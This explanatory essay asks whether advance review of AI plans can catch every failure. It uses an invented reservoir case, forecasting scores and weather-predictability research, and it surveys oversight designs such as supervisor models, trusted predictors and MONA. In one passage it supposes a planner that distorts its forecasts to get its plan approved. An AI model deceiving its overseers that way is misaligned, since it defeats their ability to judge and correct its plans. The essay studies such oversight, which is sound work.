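# Can Some Failures of AI Plans Escape Every Overseer? Unresolved Facts and the Limits of Advance Review

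## What an overseer of AI plans does, and the two views of what it can miss

An AI system that can carry out long tasks often starts from a plan, a series of steps meant to bring about some result. The system that proposes the plan is the planner. The overseer, which may be a person, another AI system, or a person with AI help, approves, changes or rejects the plan before anyone carries it out. Similarly, a building inspector reads the drawings before the concrete is poured, and a hospital's ethics board reads a trial protocol before the first patient takes the drug. All of these reviewers have to judge consequences that have not happened yet. Reviewing an AI's plan poses a further difficulty because the planner may know the subject far better than the overseer does.

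One test in *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of how well AI models catch the failures of AI agents, illustrates an overseer's job on a small scale. An agent works through an office task in a simulated company. Before each irreversible action, a second AI model, the supervisor, receives the task, the list of tools the agent can use, a record of every step so far, and the pending action. The supervisor can let the action through or replace it with one of its own, but it can step in only once per run. The test penalizes the supervisor for letting a mistake through and for interrupting an agent that was going to succeed. The second penalty matters because an overseer that rejected every plan would never miss a failure but would be useless.

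Researchers call the problem of overseeing a more capable planner scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the field as a search for methods that let weaker but trustworthy overseers (humans, small models, groups of imperfect evaluators) supervise stronger systems. Usually, other AI systems help the overseer. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge hears points it would have missed alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's account of how it hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens, so they do not rely on human overseers alone. Most of this work is still research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*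 (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Why review comes before execution

Some oversight methods can learn from their failures. In Overman and Bayati's method, several weak overseers score each action a stronger agent is considering, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system penalizes each action more the further its scores are from the default's, then picks the action that comes out best after the penalty. The penalty is given more weight after a bad outcome and less after a good one, which over many decisions keeps the rate of bad outcomes close to a limit the user chooses. But the method needs some bad outcomes to learn from, so its guarantee is of little use for a one-time decision that can't be reversed.

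*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about kill switches and rollbacks, existing emergency tools that stop a system or restore an earlier state after something has gone wrong. It warns that they may not work on AI agents, partly because agents can act faster than people can follow and partly because an irreversible action may leave no earlier state to restore. Shah and colleagues add that when a harm is severe enough, people cannot wait to see it happen before deciding how to prevent it.

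An overseer in this position can rely only on foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds the same restriction into the training of AI systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for eventual outcomes, so the system can learn long strategies that score well for reasons no human understands. Under MONA, the overseer instead rates each action by how useful it looks for the future, and the reward depends on that rating. The overseer can put great effort into the rating, even running prediction markets or entire research projects, but cannot use what actually happened. As a result, the system also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. How well this works depends heavily on how far ahead the overseer can see.

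### The trusted predictor

An overseer could use a machine to predict a plan's consequences. If that machine were the planner, it might distort the forecast to get its plan approved. To avoid this problem, the overseer could use a trusted predictor, which is a forecasting system that reports its best estimate of a plan's consequences and has no aim of its own in doing so.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design for such an overseer, called Scientist AI. Software first sorts the source material. If a newspaper wrote that a dam is sound, the system records that the newspaper made the claim and treats the dam's soundness as an open question. Only things like direct measurements, finished computations and proofs enter as facts. A model then learns to give each open statement the probability that the evidence supports.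 Its training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts, so it has no direct incentive to steer events through what it forecasts. In use, separate code uses the model to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause particular harms, and blocks the action if the probability crosses a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The surrounding system compares the predicted benefits, harms and uncertainty with limits set beforehand, and only then permits the installation. The design is unfinished, since Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting software must achieve but leave the algorithm to later work.

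A predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues say their predictor aims at what someone could reasonably anticipate from all the available information, which may differ from the truth. Their safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes the predictor makes because it had too little data or computing power. Trust therefore addresses the worry that the predictor is deceiving the overseer, but leaves open how much even a completely honest forecast could reveal.

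### Two views of what review can miss

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have published two opposing views on that question.

According to the unresolved-facts view, some failures depend on a fact that is still open when the overseer has to decide. The information set is everything that could be known at the time of review, whether or not the overseer has looked at it. An unresolved fact is one that decides whether the plan fails but cannot be determined from the information set. A more capable overseer can infer more from the information set and may estimate the odds of failure very well, but no increase in ability would let it say whether the failure will happen. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the view a basis in physics. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small uncertainties grow exponentially.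 Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum effects limit how precise any instrument can be. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days a forecaster does better by looking up the historical climate of the place. They conclude that such limits would apply to a mind of any intelligence.

According to the better-predictor view, people call a failure unforeseeable when they mean that they did not foresee it. On this view, every failure that reviewers have missed so far involved a measurement nobody took or an inference that was too hard for them, and a strong enough trusted predictor would have caught it. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of missing skill. In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the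 game that it was brilliant. They could see the whole board, so they had the same data as the machine. On missing data, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that how hard an outcome is to predict always depends on the information someone holds, and that nobody can know when better measurement and better models can no longer improve predictions. AI forecasters are also improving fast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which the AI team trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie.

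Few writers hold either view in its pure form. Yan and Rahal allow that some outcomes may be purely random and some data impossible to collect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position between the two views. Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, argues that neither an AI nor a human could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. This resembles the unresolved-facts view, but he attributes the unpredictability to a lack of adequate data and explicitly not to randomness. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review, he grants that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, and that a powerful AI with rich data might in principle give an accurate range of probabilities for them.

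### A reservoir on 1 March

Suppose a town takes its water from one reservoir, and an AI system plans the reservoir's operation. On 1 March the planner proposes lowering the water level so that crews can repair parts of the dam that are normally underwater and the reservoir has room to catch a flood. The plan relies on later rain and streamflow to bring the level back up. The overseer must approve or reject the proposal that day, and released water can't be recovered. The plan fails if the town runs short of water in August.

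The town is invented, but operators of real reservoirs face the same choice. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, a weather and water research center at the University of California San Diego, describes how operators hold water when the forecast is dry and release it when storms are on the way. Repairs complicate that decision. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A popular Utah reservoir hits its lowest point in 50 years* (2026) reported that, during a drought, work on a leaking pipeline beneath Pineview Reservoir took the lake to its lowest point in more than 50 years. In 2024, for a $2 billion repair project, New York City drained an aqueduct that usually supplies more than half of its water, and then had months of little rain. ABC News' *NYC concerned about low reservoir levels after months of little rain* reported that the city's reservoirs were at 63% of capacity, when about 79%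 would have been normal. The city soon paused the repairs and, according to ABC News' *NYC issues first drought warning in 22 years*, began to refill the aqueduct.

If the invented town does run short in August, there are at least four ways it could have happened:

- The planner made an error when it calculated the inflow, the water that streams carry into the reservoir. Every figure it needed was available on 1 March, and someone who redid the sum correctly would have found the slip.
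- A valve in the dam has a crack, and water escapes through it all summer. The crack was there on 1 March, but nobody had inspected the valve. Shah and colleagues describe a close relative of this case, an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- The summer is dry. The calculation was right and the valve was sound, but the rain that the planner counted on did not fall.
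- Farmers pump more water once the town publishes its water forecast. They read in the spring that August supplies look ample, plant thirstier crops, and use up the margin that the forecast had reported.

The better-predictor view stresses the inflow error and the cracked valve. In both cases, the shortage follows from a lapse in skill or a gap in the data that someone could have corrected before the vote. Inspections can reveal hidden damage of this kind. After complaints about low water in a lake in Norway, Maine, engineers inspected the dam for leaks. They found no significant loss of water, but they found a faulty spillway and other weaknesses that could have led to a catastrophic failure in high water. Bangor Daily News (2025) noted that the damage might have gone undetected had the lake stayed full.

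Supporters of the unresolved-facts view stress the dry summer. Its nearest real counterpart is Lake Mendocino in California, where heavy rain in December 2012 raised the water enough to require a release. The later storms of that season never came, a drought of several years set in, and the released water was lost. Defenders of better prediction can point out that the rules at the time told operators to empty the flood space regardless of the forecast. Eos, a magazine of earth and space science, reports that a trial of using forecasts from 2014 to 2020 raised stored water by nearly 20%. The trial is good evidence that the old rules wasted water, but it does not show that anyone in December 2012 could have seen the drought coming.

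The farmers' case seems to fit both views. On 1 March the farmers have not decided how much to pump, and their decision will depend partly on a forecast that the town has not yet published, so the amount they will pump looks like an unresolved fact. But Bengio and colleagues have their predictor treat publishing a forecast as another action whose consequences it must estimate, so the farmers' response becomes part of what it predicts.

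## Define the failure and what would count as detecting it

Suppose the invented town runs short of water because the summer was dry. A supporter of the unresolved-facts view says that no overseer could have caught this on 1 March. A supporter of the better-predictor view replies that any competent overseer would have caught it, since every water manager knows that some summers are dry. The two could agree on every fact about the weather and the dam and still disagree about this, because "failure" and "catch" each have two meanings.

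### A bad outcome and a bad decision

In the everyday sense, the plan fails if the taps run dry in August, which is a bad outcome. The approval on 1 March is a bad decision if the risk was not worth taking, given what the overseer could have known that day. Either can happen without the other. An overseer who approves a plan with a 60% chance of a shortage has probably decided badly, even if a wet July then fills the reservoir. If the risk was tiny and the benefit large, approving the plan may have been a good decision even if the town later has to buy water and truck it in.

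Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" to be judged by "the stakes and the odds". They showed that people find this hard. Twenty students rated a series of decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds and were told to rate the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the same effect.

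Outcomes can still be good evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect a mistake when things go wrong. After a shortage, the town has good reason to ask whether the overseer checked the inflow figures. The number of failures over a long run of similar plans also shows whether the stated odds were about right. But in the heart case, the students learned nothing more from the man's death about whether the physician had chosen well, because they already had the odds.

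If "failure" means a bad decision, an ideal overseer could detect every failure. Whether the approval is wise depends on the plan, the information set and how much the town could lose, and the overseer can weigh all of these on 1 March. The two views must therefore disagree about bad outcomes.

### Knowing the outcome and knowing the odds

An overseer might detect that the plan will fail, or only that it has a certain chance of failing. To separate the two, let $p^*$ be the probability of failure that an ideal reasoner would assign, given the plan and the information set. The ideal reasoner makes no mistakes and has unlimited time, but knows nothing outside the information set.

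$p^*$ can change a great deal with the information it is based on. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026) uses the same symbol for the true probability of an event given only the text of a forecasting question, which is far less than everything anyone could find out. The chance of a cracked valve might be 2% given only a written description of the dam, but it is 0 or 1 given everything an inspector could see that day.

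Nobody can observe $p^*$ directly because, as Dai and colleagues note, each event happens only once and the result is only a yes or no. A shortage in August does not prove that 5% was the wrong number in March. A $p^*$ between 0 and 1 also does not imply that the shortage had no cause. A dry summer has physical causes, but the information available in March may not reveal them.

An overseer can know the outcome in advance only if $p^*$ is close to 0 or 1. If the planner's inflow error is large enough to make a shortage nearly certain, $p^*$ is close to 1, and a sufficiently careful overseer can say that the plan will fail. To know the odds, the overseer only needs to state a probability close to $p^*$, whatever $p^*$ is. In the dry-summer case, even an ideal overseer can know only the odds.

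### How much error better reasoning can remove

Forecasters have a standard way to measure this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the ones below.)

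Say the overseer states a probability of failure $q$. With probability $p^*$ the plan fails and the score is $(1-q)^2$. With probability $1-p^*$ it succeeds and the score is $q^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$p^*(1-q)^2 + (1-p^*)q^2 = p^* - 2p^*q + q^2.$$

Adding and subtracting $(p^*)^2$ turns this into

$$p^*(1-p^*) + (q-p^*)^2.$$

The term $(q-p^*)^2$ is the reducible error. It is the squared difference between the overseer's probability and the best available one, and it falls to zero as the overseer gets better at reasoning from the information set. The term $p^*(1-p^*)$ is the irreducible error, which the overseer cannot change because it does not depend on $q$. It is largest, at 0.25, when $p^*$ is one half, and it is zero only when the information set determines the outcome.

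The reducible error is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$, so the overseer's best policy is to state its honest estimate. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines to mean that a forecaster who states anything other than the true probabilities must expect a worse score. Exaggerating confidence therefore doesn't help, and Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

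In a simplified version of the reservoir example, without the inflow error, the valve or the farmers, the town runs short only if the summer is dry. Given everything anyone could know on 1 March, the chance of that is 5%. An ideal overseer states 5% and has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, which is the lowest possible. An overly cautious overseer who says 20% has an expected score of 0.07. One who sees no risk and says 0% has an expected score of 0.05, which is hardly worse than the ideal.

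Average Brier scores can be misleading when failures are rare. The overseer who says 0% has missed the one thing the town needed to know, but the penalty is only 0.0025, so an overseer who can't detect failures can look nearly as good as a perfect one. The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a shortage would do.

### A thousand reservoirs

Out of 1,000 plans like this one, each with a 5% chance of a dry summer, about 50 would fail. The plans are for reservoirs in different places and years, so a single drought cannot hit them all. In March the ideal overseer would give every plan the same 5% chance of failure, because nothing in the information set distinguishes the 50 that will fail.

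If the overseer approves every plan, about 50 towns run short. If it rejects every plan, it spares those towns but also blocks about 950 plans that would have succeeded. Rejecting 100 plans at random would stop about 5 failures and block about 95 good plans. However many it rejects, it blocks about 19 good plans for each bad one, and a cleverer overseer with the same information does no better. A risk threshold like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would block all 1,000 plans if set at 1% and allow all of them if set at 10%.

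So nobody can detect these failures in March, in the sense of picking them out, but anyone can avoid them by refusing the plan. The man with the heart condition can turn down an 8% risk of dying without knowing whether he would be one of the 8%, and the town can likewise decline to release the water without knowing whether there will be a shortage in August. An overseer who knew about the 5% risk knew enough to refuse, so "nobody could have seen it coming" is a weak defense. Whether the overseer should refuse depends on how bad a shortage would be and what might happen to the dam if it isn't repaired.

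I think this settles much of the disagreement about the dry summer. No overseer could have named the towns that would fail, as the unresolved-facts view holds, but a competent overseer would have seen the danger, as the better-predictor view holds.

### What "no overseer" means

Whether any possible overseer could have detected a failure depends on what overseers are allowed to do. The formula supports the claim that none could when overseers have a fixed set of information, even if they can reason without limit. If two plans look identical in every respect that anyone could know about, even a superintelligence has no basis for treating them differently.

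The claim changes if the overseer may wait or gather more data. Suppose the overseers of the 1,000 plans can postpone their decisions to 1 June, after the spring rain has fallen. Suppose also that 100 of the reservoirs then have a 41% risk of a shortage and the other 900 have a 1% risk. The expected number of failures is still 50, but an overseer can now reject the 100 risky plans. This prevents about 41 shortages and blocks about 59 good plans, or about 1.4 good plans blocked for each shortage prevented, instead of 19.

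The average floor also falls, from 0.0475 to 0.0331. The difference, 0.0144, is the average squared distance between the new probabilities and the old 5%. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove that, in general, new information lowers the irreducible error by the average squared change in the best available probability. They conclude that error is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster can observe.

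A good track record doesn't show that an overseer has reached the floor. Suppose that 50 of another 1,000 dams have a cracked valve that will cause a shortage, and that an overseer who never inspects valves says 5% for every dam. About 5% of the plans fail, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often failures happen. The average score is 0.0475, the same as the ideal overseer's score for dry summers. But an overseer who had the valves inspected would know which plans would fail and score close to zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a similar example, in which a forecaster says 50% for everyone although half the cases have a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance.

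Brier's data show the same thing with real weather. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions he listed. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, but the actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they distinguished some of the wet occasions from the dry ones. Someone who knew only how often it rained might have thought 0.42 was the lowest achievable score. So when people call a failure undetectable, defenders of better prediction can reasonably ask whether somebody simply didn't look for it.

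The information set includes a crack that an inspector could have found on 1 March, but not a year of readings from a soil-moisture sensor that nobody installed, since by then it was too late to collect them. The town could have bought the sensor a year earlier, though, so a failure that is undetectable on the day of review can still result partly from an earlier choice about what to measure. A claim that no overseer could have detected a failure therefore needs a date and a list of the data that could have been obtained by then.

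### Is a lost bet a failure of oversight?

One might object that the dry summer should not count against oversight. If the overseer correctly reported a 5% risk, and the town was reasonable to accept it, then a "failure that escapes every overseer" like this one is just bad luck.

Philosophers have debated this as outcome luck, or luck in how an action turns out. The objection rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things under their control. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of one of them, it seems wrong to blame that driver more than the other.

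Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argues that ordinary judgment doesn't follow the principle. A driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked has little to reproach himself for if no child runs into the road. If a child does and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, though his negligence was the same. Nagel extends the point to decisions under uncertainty. He argues that how things turn out determines what the person has done, so there need not be a choice that is beyond reproach in light of what the person knew at the time. Yet he also says that holding people morally accountable for such results resembles strict liability (legal liability without fault) and seems irrational. He thinks we still hold both judgments after reflection, and he offers no solution.

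On blame, Williams (1981), in an essay also called *Moral Luck*, gives the objection more support than his Gauguin example suggests. In that example, a painter loosely based on Gauguin leaves people with claims on him in order to pursue his art, and Williams argues that only success could justify the choice. If that held for the reservoir, nobody could say until August whether the approval was justified. But Williams is writing about choices that shape the rest of a person's life, including the point of view from which they later judge the choice. For ordinary decisions in an ongoing series, he thinks regret is properly about how well the person deliberated, and shows itself in a resolve to think better next time. An overseer who reviews plan after plan is much closer to this ordinary case.

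Experimental evidence supports it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. A written record of the overseer's estimate, made before August, would leave less room for that assumption.

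So the objection is largely right about blame. An overseer who reported the correct odds of a risk the town had reason to accept did the job properly. But whether a bet is fair depends partly on whose goods are at stake. Williams observes that a trustee may not gamble with the money of the children he acts for, even if they would get all the winnings, and that the gamble remains objectionable even if it succeeds. Similarly, if the residents would have accepted a 1% risk and the overseer approved a 5% risk, a wet summer would not make that approval right.

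The people a plan harms also care about more than blame. A household without water still needs it, whether or not anyone decided badly in March. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and may still feel that he should try to make amends. Williams adds that people who have been cheated, used or injured for the sake of a larger good may refuse a justification that everyone else accepts. That description fits a downstream village that never agreed to the risk better than it fits a town whose own council voted for it.

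The philosopher Michael Zimmerman draws a distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that accommodates both sides. Someone whose action turns out badly may be responsible for more things than someone who did the same and got lucky, without being more blameworthy. By that standard, if two overseers review the plan equally well but only one town gets enough rain, the other town's overseer is responsible for a water shortage but is no more to blame.

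Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a similar idea to people who set rules for an AI agent before it acts. They argue that these people owe an explanation to those the agent harms, even if the rules were reasonable and they followed up conscientiously, because they had the chance to take precautions. Owing an explanation does not mean deserving blame, and Baum and colleagues treat who should pay compensation as a third question. They discuss standing rules rather than the approval of a single plan, but an overseer who can reject a plan has an even clearer chance to take precautions.

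The dry summer was bad luck, but it should still be counted, because a town that knows it will lose about one such bet in twenty can arrange tanker trucks and emergency supplies before it lowers the water level.

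## Ask whether the deciding fact exists yet

For any possible failure, an overseer can ask whether something that already exists on the day of review determines whether it will happen, and whether anyone could measure that thing precisely enough in time. For the cracked valve, both answers are yes, so the overseer should send an inspector.

The dry summer is a harder case. On 1 March nobody can inspect August's weather, but it will develop from air, oceans and soil that already exist. Whether their current state settles that weather is a question about both physics and instruments.

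### Laplace's intellect and the open future

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and can analyze all of it. Such an intellect, he wrote, would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as clearly as the past. If Laplace was right, the August shortage is as settled on 1 March as the crack in the valve. The only difference is that the evidence for the shortage is spread through the whole atmosphere instead of being in one piece of metal.

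Quantum mechanics gives a reason to doubt this. Two radioactive atoms can be identical in every respect, yet one decays within the hour and the other lasts a century. On the standard reading, nothing about the atoms beforehand explains the difference, so even Laplace's intellect could state only the odds. Some physicists defend readings in which hidden details do fix the outcome, but nobody has found a way to use such details for prediction. Chaos can amplify tiny differences until they change the weather, so the standard reading implies that the weather in a sufficiently distant summer is still undetermined, even for someone who knows everything about the present.

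An older reason comes from Aristotle, who considered the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the statement is already true, it seems nobody can prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nobody can bring it about. One way out, often credited to Aristotle himself, is to say that the statement is not yet true or false. On this view the future is open, and on 1 March there is no fact about August for anyone to know. Opponents reply that the statement is already true or false and people have to wait to learn which.

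The overseer doesn't need to take a side. Even if "August will be dry" is already true on 1 March, that helps the town only if something measurable in March differs from what it would have been before a wet August. The same is true if the weather is deterministic. Watching the weather may not even reveal whether it is. *Are deterministic descriptions and indeterministic descriptions observationally equivalent?* proves that many deterministic systems have a random counterpart that yields the same predictions, and that every random process has a deterministic one. The approval depends on how precisely someone can measure the present and how much the remaining error will grow.

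### How much time a better measurement buys

Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, consider a forecaster who has a perfect model of a deterministic system and an infinitely long record of past observations, each containing a little noise. They show that the forecaster still can't identify the system's exact state. A set of states fits the record equally well, so an accurate forecast has to spread probability over that set. If the observations were exact, they note, a finite number of readings of a single quantity would generally be enough to work out the full state, and the forecaster could then predict forever.

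How soon the noise ruins a forecast depends on the average rate $\lambda$ at which errors grow. After a time $t$, a small initial error $e_0$ in a chaotic system has become

$$e(t) = e_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, $a$. Setting $e(T) = a$ and solving for $T$ gives the forecast horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{e_0}.$$

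Because the initial error sits inside a logarithm, large improvements in measurement buy modest amounts of time. If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2 / 2$, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds $\ln 1000 / 0.35$, about 20 days, and another 20 days would take another factor of a thousand. Two days is a reasonable figure for weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that the large atmospheric models of the time generally gave doubling times between two and four days. (He added that growth slows as errors get larger and stops when the forecast is no better than a realistic guess, so the formula applies only while errors are small.)

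There are 153 days from 1 March to 1 August, so an error that doubles every two days would double more than 76 times. The initial error would therefore have to be about $10^{23}$ times smaller than the error the town can tolerate. If the town could tolerate an error of one degree, its thermometers would have to be right to the 23rd decimal place. Air doesn't have a temperature that exact, because temperature is an average over constantly moving molecules.

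The formula allows prediction over any horizon, given enough precision. Lorenz came to think that this was too optimistic for the atmosphere.

### Why the total may be finite

In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) distinguished two kinds of error in weather forecasting. Errors in the coarse structure of the weather, which ordinary observing networks can pick up, double in about three days. If these were the only errors, each halving of the observation error would add three days to the forecast, and good forecasts several weeks ahead might eventually be possible. But errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, and after a day or so they cause noticeable errors in the coarse structure. Halving the fine errors, which Lorenz called "a formidable task", would extend the forecast only by hours or less. He considered this spread from fine to coarse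 structure less firmly established than the doubling times.

The idea came from a technical paper he had published in 1969. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains it with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Someone buys a bigger computer and halves the size of the boxes. The model now represents smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the finer boxes add 3.5 days rather than another seven. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

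$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original range. A model that started with a range of five days would end at 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, or 10 days. Under the horizon formula for simple chaos, a forecaster can reach any date by making the initial error small enough, but in Lorenz's 1969 account, forecasts can't get past a certain date unless the initial error is zero.

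The result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first range is $T_0$ and each refinement adds a fraction $r$ of the time the previous one added, the total is $T_0/(1-r)$. The total is twice the first range when $r$ is 0.5, ten times when $r$ is 0.9, and unlimited when $r$ is 1. A scaling argument in slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, connects $r$ to how the air's kinetic energy is divided between large and small eddies. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves that fit in a given distance) falls off as $k^{-p}$, the time an error needs to spread to eddies twice as large is proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$. These times add up to a finite total only if $p$ is less than 3. In Lorenz's turbulent flow, $p$ is 5/3, so each halving of eddy size multiplies the time by about 0.63, and the total is about 2.7 times the first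 term.

According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, most meteorologists accept Lorenz's theory, but fewer accept the model behind it, mainly because the model uses equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for the 5/3 distribution. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further, arguing that interactions among a great many motions can make the large-scale flow more predictable.

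No one has proved that the limit follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, either. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether it did, and linked the question to the open problem of whether smooth solutions always exist. That problem is no longer open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that a smooth solution can break down in finite time. But such a breakdown doesn't show that forecasts of ordinary weather have a fixed horizon, so the case for the limit still rests mostly on simulations.

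### What AI weather models show about the limit

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early atmospheric model. The paper also lists more recent estimates. One study found that forecasts for the middle latitudes could reach about 15 days if initial errors fell tenfold. In experiments with finer models, the limit was 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics, and averaging over many forecasts extended the limit to about 23 days.

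AI weather models have greatly changed practical forecasting. Most are trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead, and they forecast further ahead by running repeatedly on their own output. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones.

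An extra day of accurate forecasting at a range of three days helps people in a storm's path, but it is not evidence about forecasts for day 30. Forecasts can improve a lot without changing the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, because most fail for more ordinary reasons first. Lorenz said in 1972 that the forecast errors of his day came mainly from incomplete observation of the coarse structure, gaps in physical knowledge and crude approximations. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and similarly suggest that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts.

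Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, using 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each one they ran the model, compared the result with the weather that actually followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to shrink the error. After ten days, the adjusted runs had 86% less error than the unadjusted ones, and each improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the model to 32 days of weather. On a standard measure of pressure patterns, those runs stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and remained statistically distinguishable from the unadjusted runs until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

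They conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least that long. But the adjustments used the outcome, and a start chosen in hindsight can contain information that nobody had at the time. Suppose errors in a system double every day, and a truly random gust shifts it by one unit on day 10. A run that began 1/1,024 of a unit off would be one unit off by day 10 and would then follow the path the gust produced. Someone with the full record could find that start, but on day 0 nobody would have had a reason to prefer it to its neighbors. So a good fit to 33 days of weather is compatible with a shorter limit on real forecasts.

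Two of Vonich and Hakim's own checks suggest that much of the gain comes from hindsight and the quirks of one model. When they gave the adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. When they added only the average of all the adjustments to the ordinary starts, which is closer to something a forecaster could do in advance, the error fell by 1 to 2% over 30 days. The average adjustment does make physical sense, though, because it strengthens the overturning circulation of the tropics, which independent balloon data suggest the reconstructed weather underestimates. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starts in real time remains an open problem.

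Other researchers have asked whether AI models contain the fast growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Palmer describes a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who started pairs of forecasts from almost identical conditions and then made the starting differences 1,000 times smaller. These tiny differences grew very quickly in physics-based models, especially in the more detailed one, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

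*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models, built to produce a range of possible forecasts, with ECMWF's physics-based system, using 50 five-day forecasts from each, all starting on 26 June 2021. Errors spread from smaller to larger scales in all four models, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this weakness is thin, because it comes from a single start date and three of the models began with small-scale errors already near their maximum. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with learned components, began with much smaller errors, and those did not grow as expected.

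Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that the training data leave out the small, fast motions. They tested it on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system in which large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly than they really do. It also forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on complete data, which reproduced the fast growth of small errors. In effect, the first network had learned the average influence of the fast motions without their errors.

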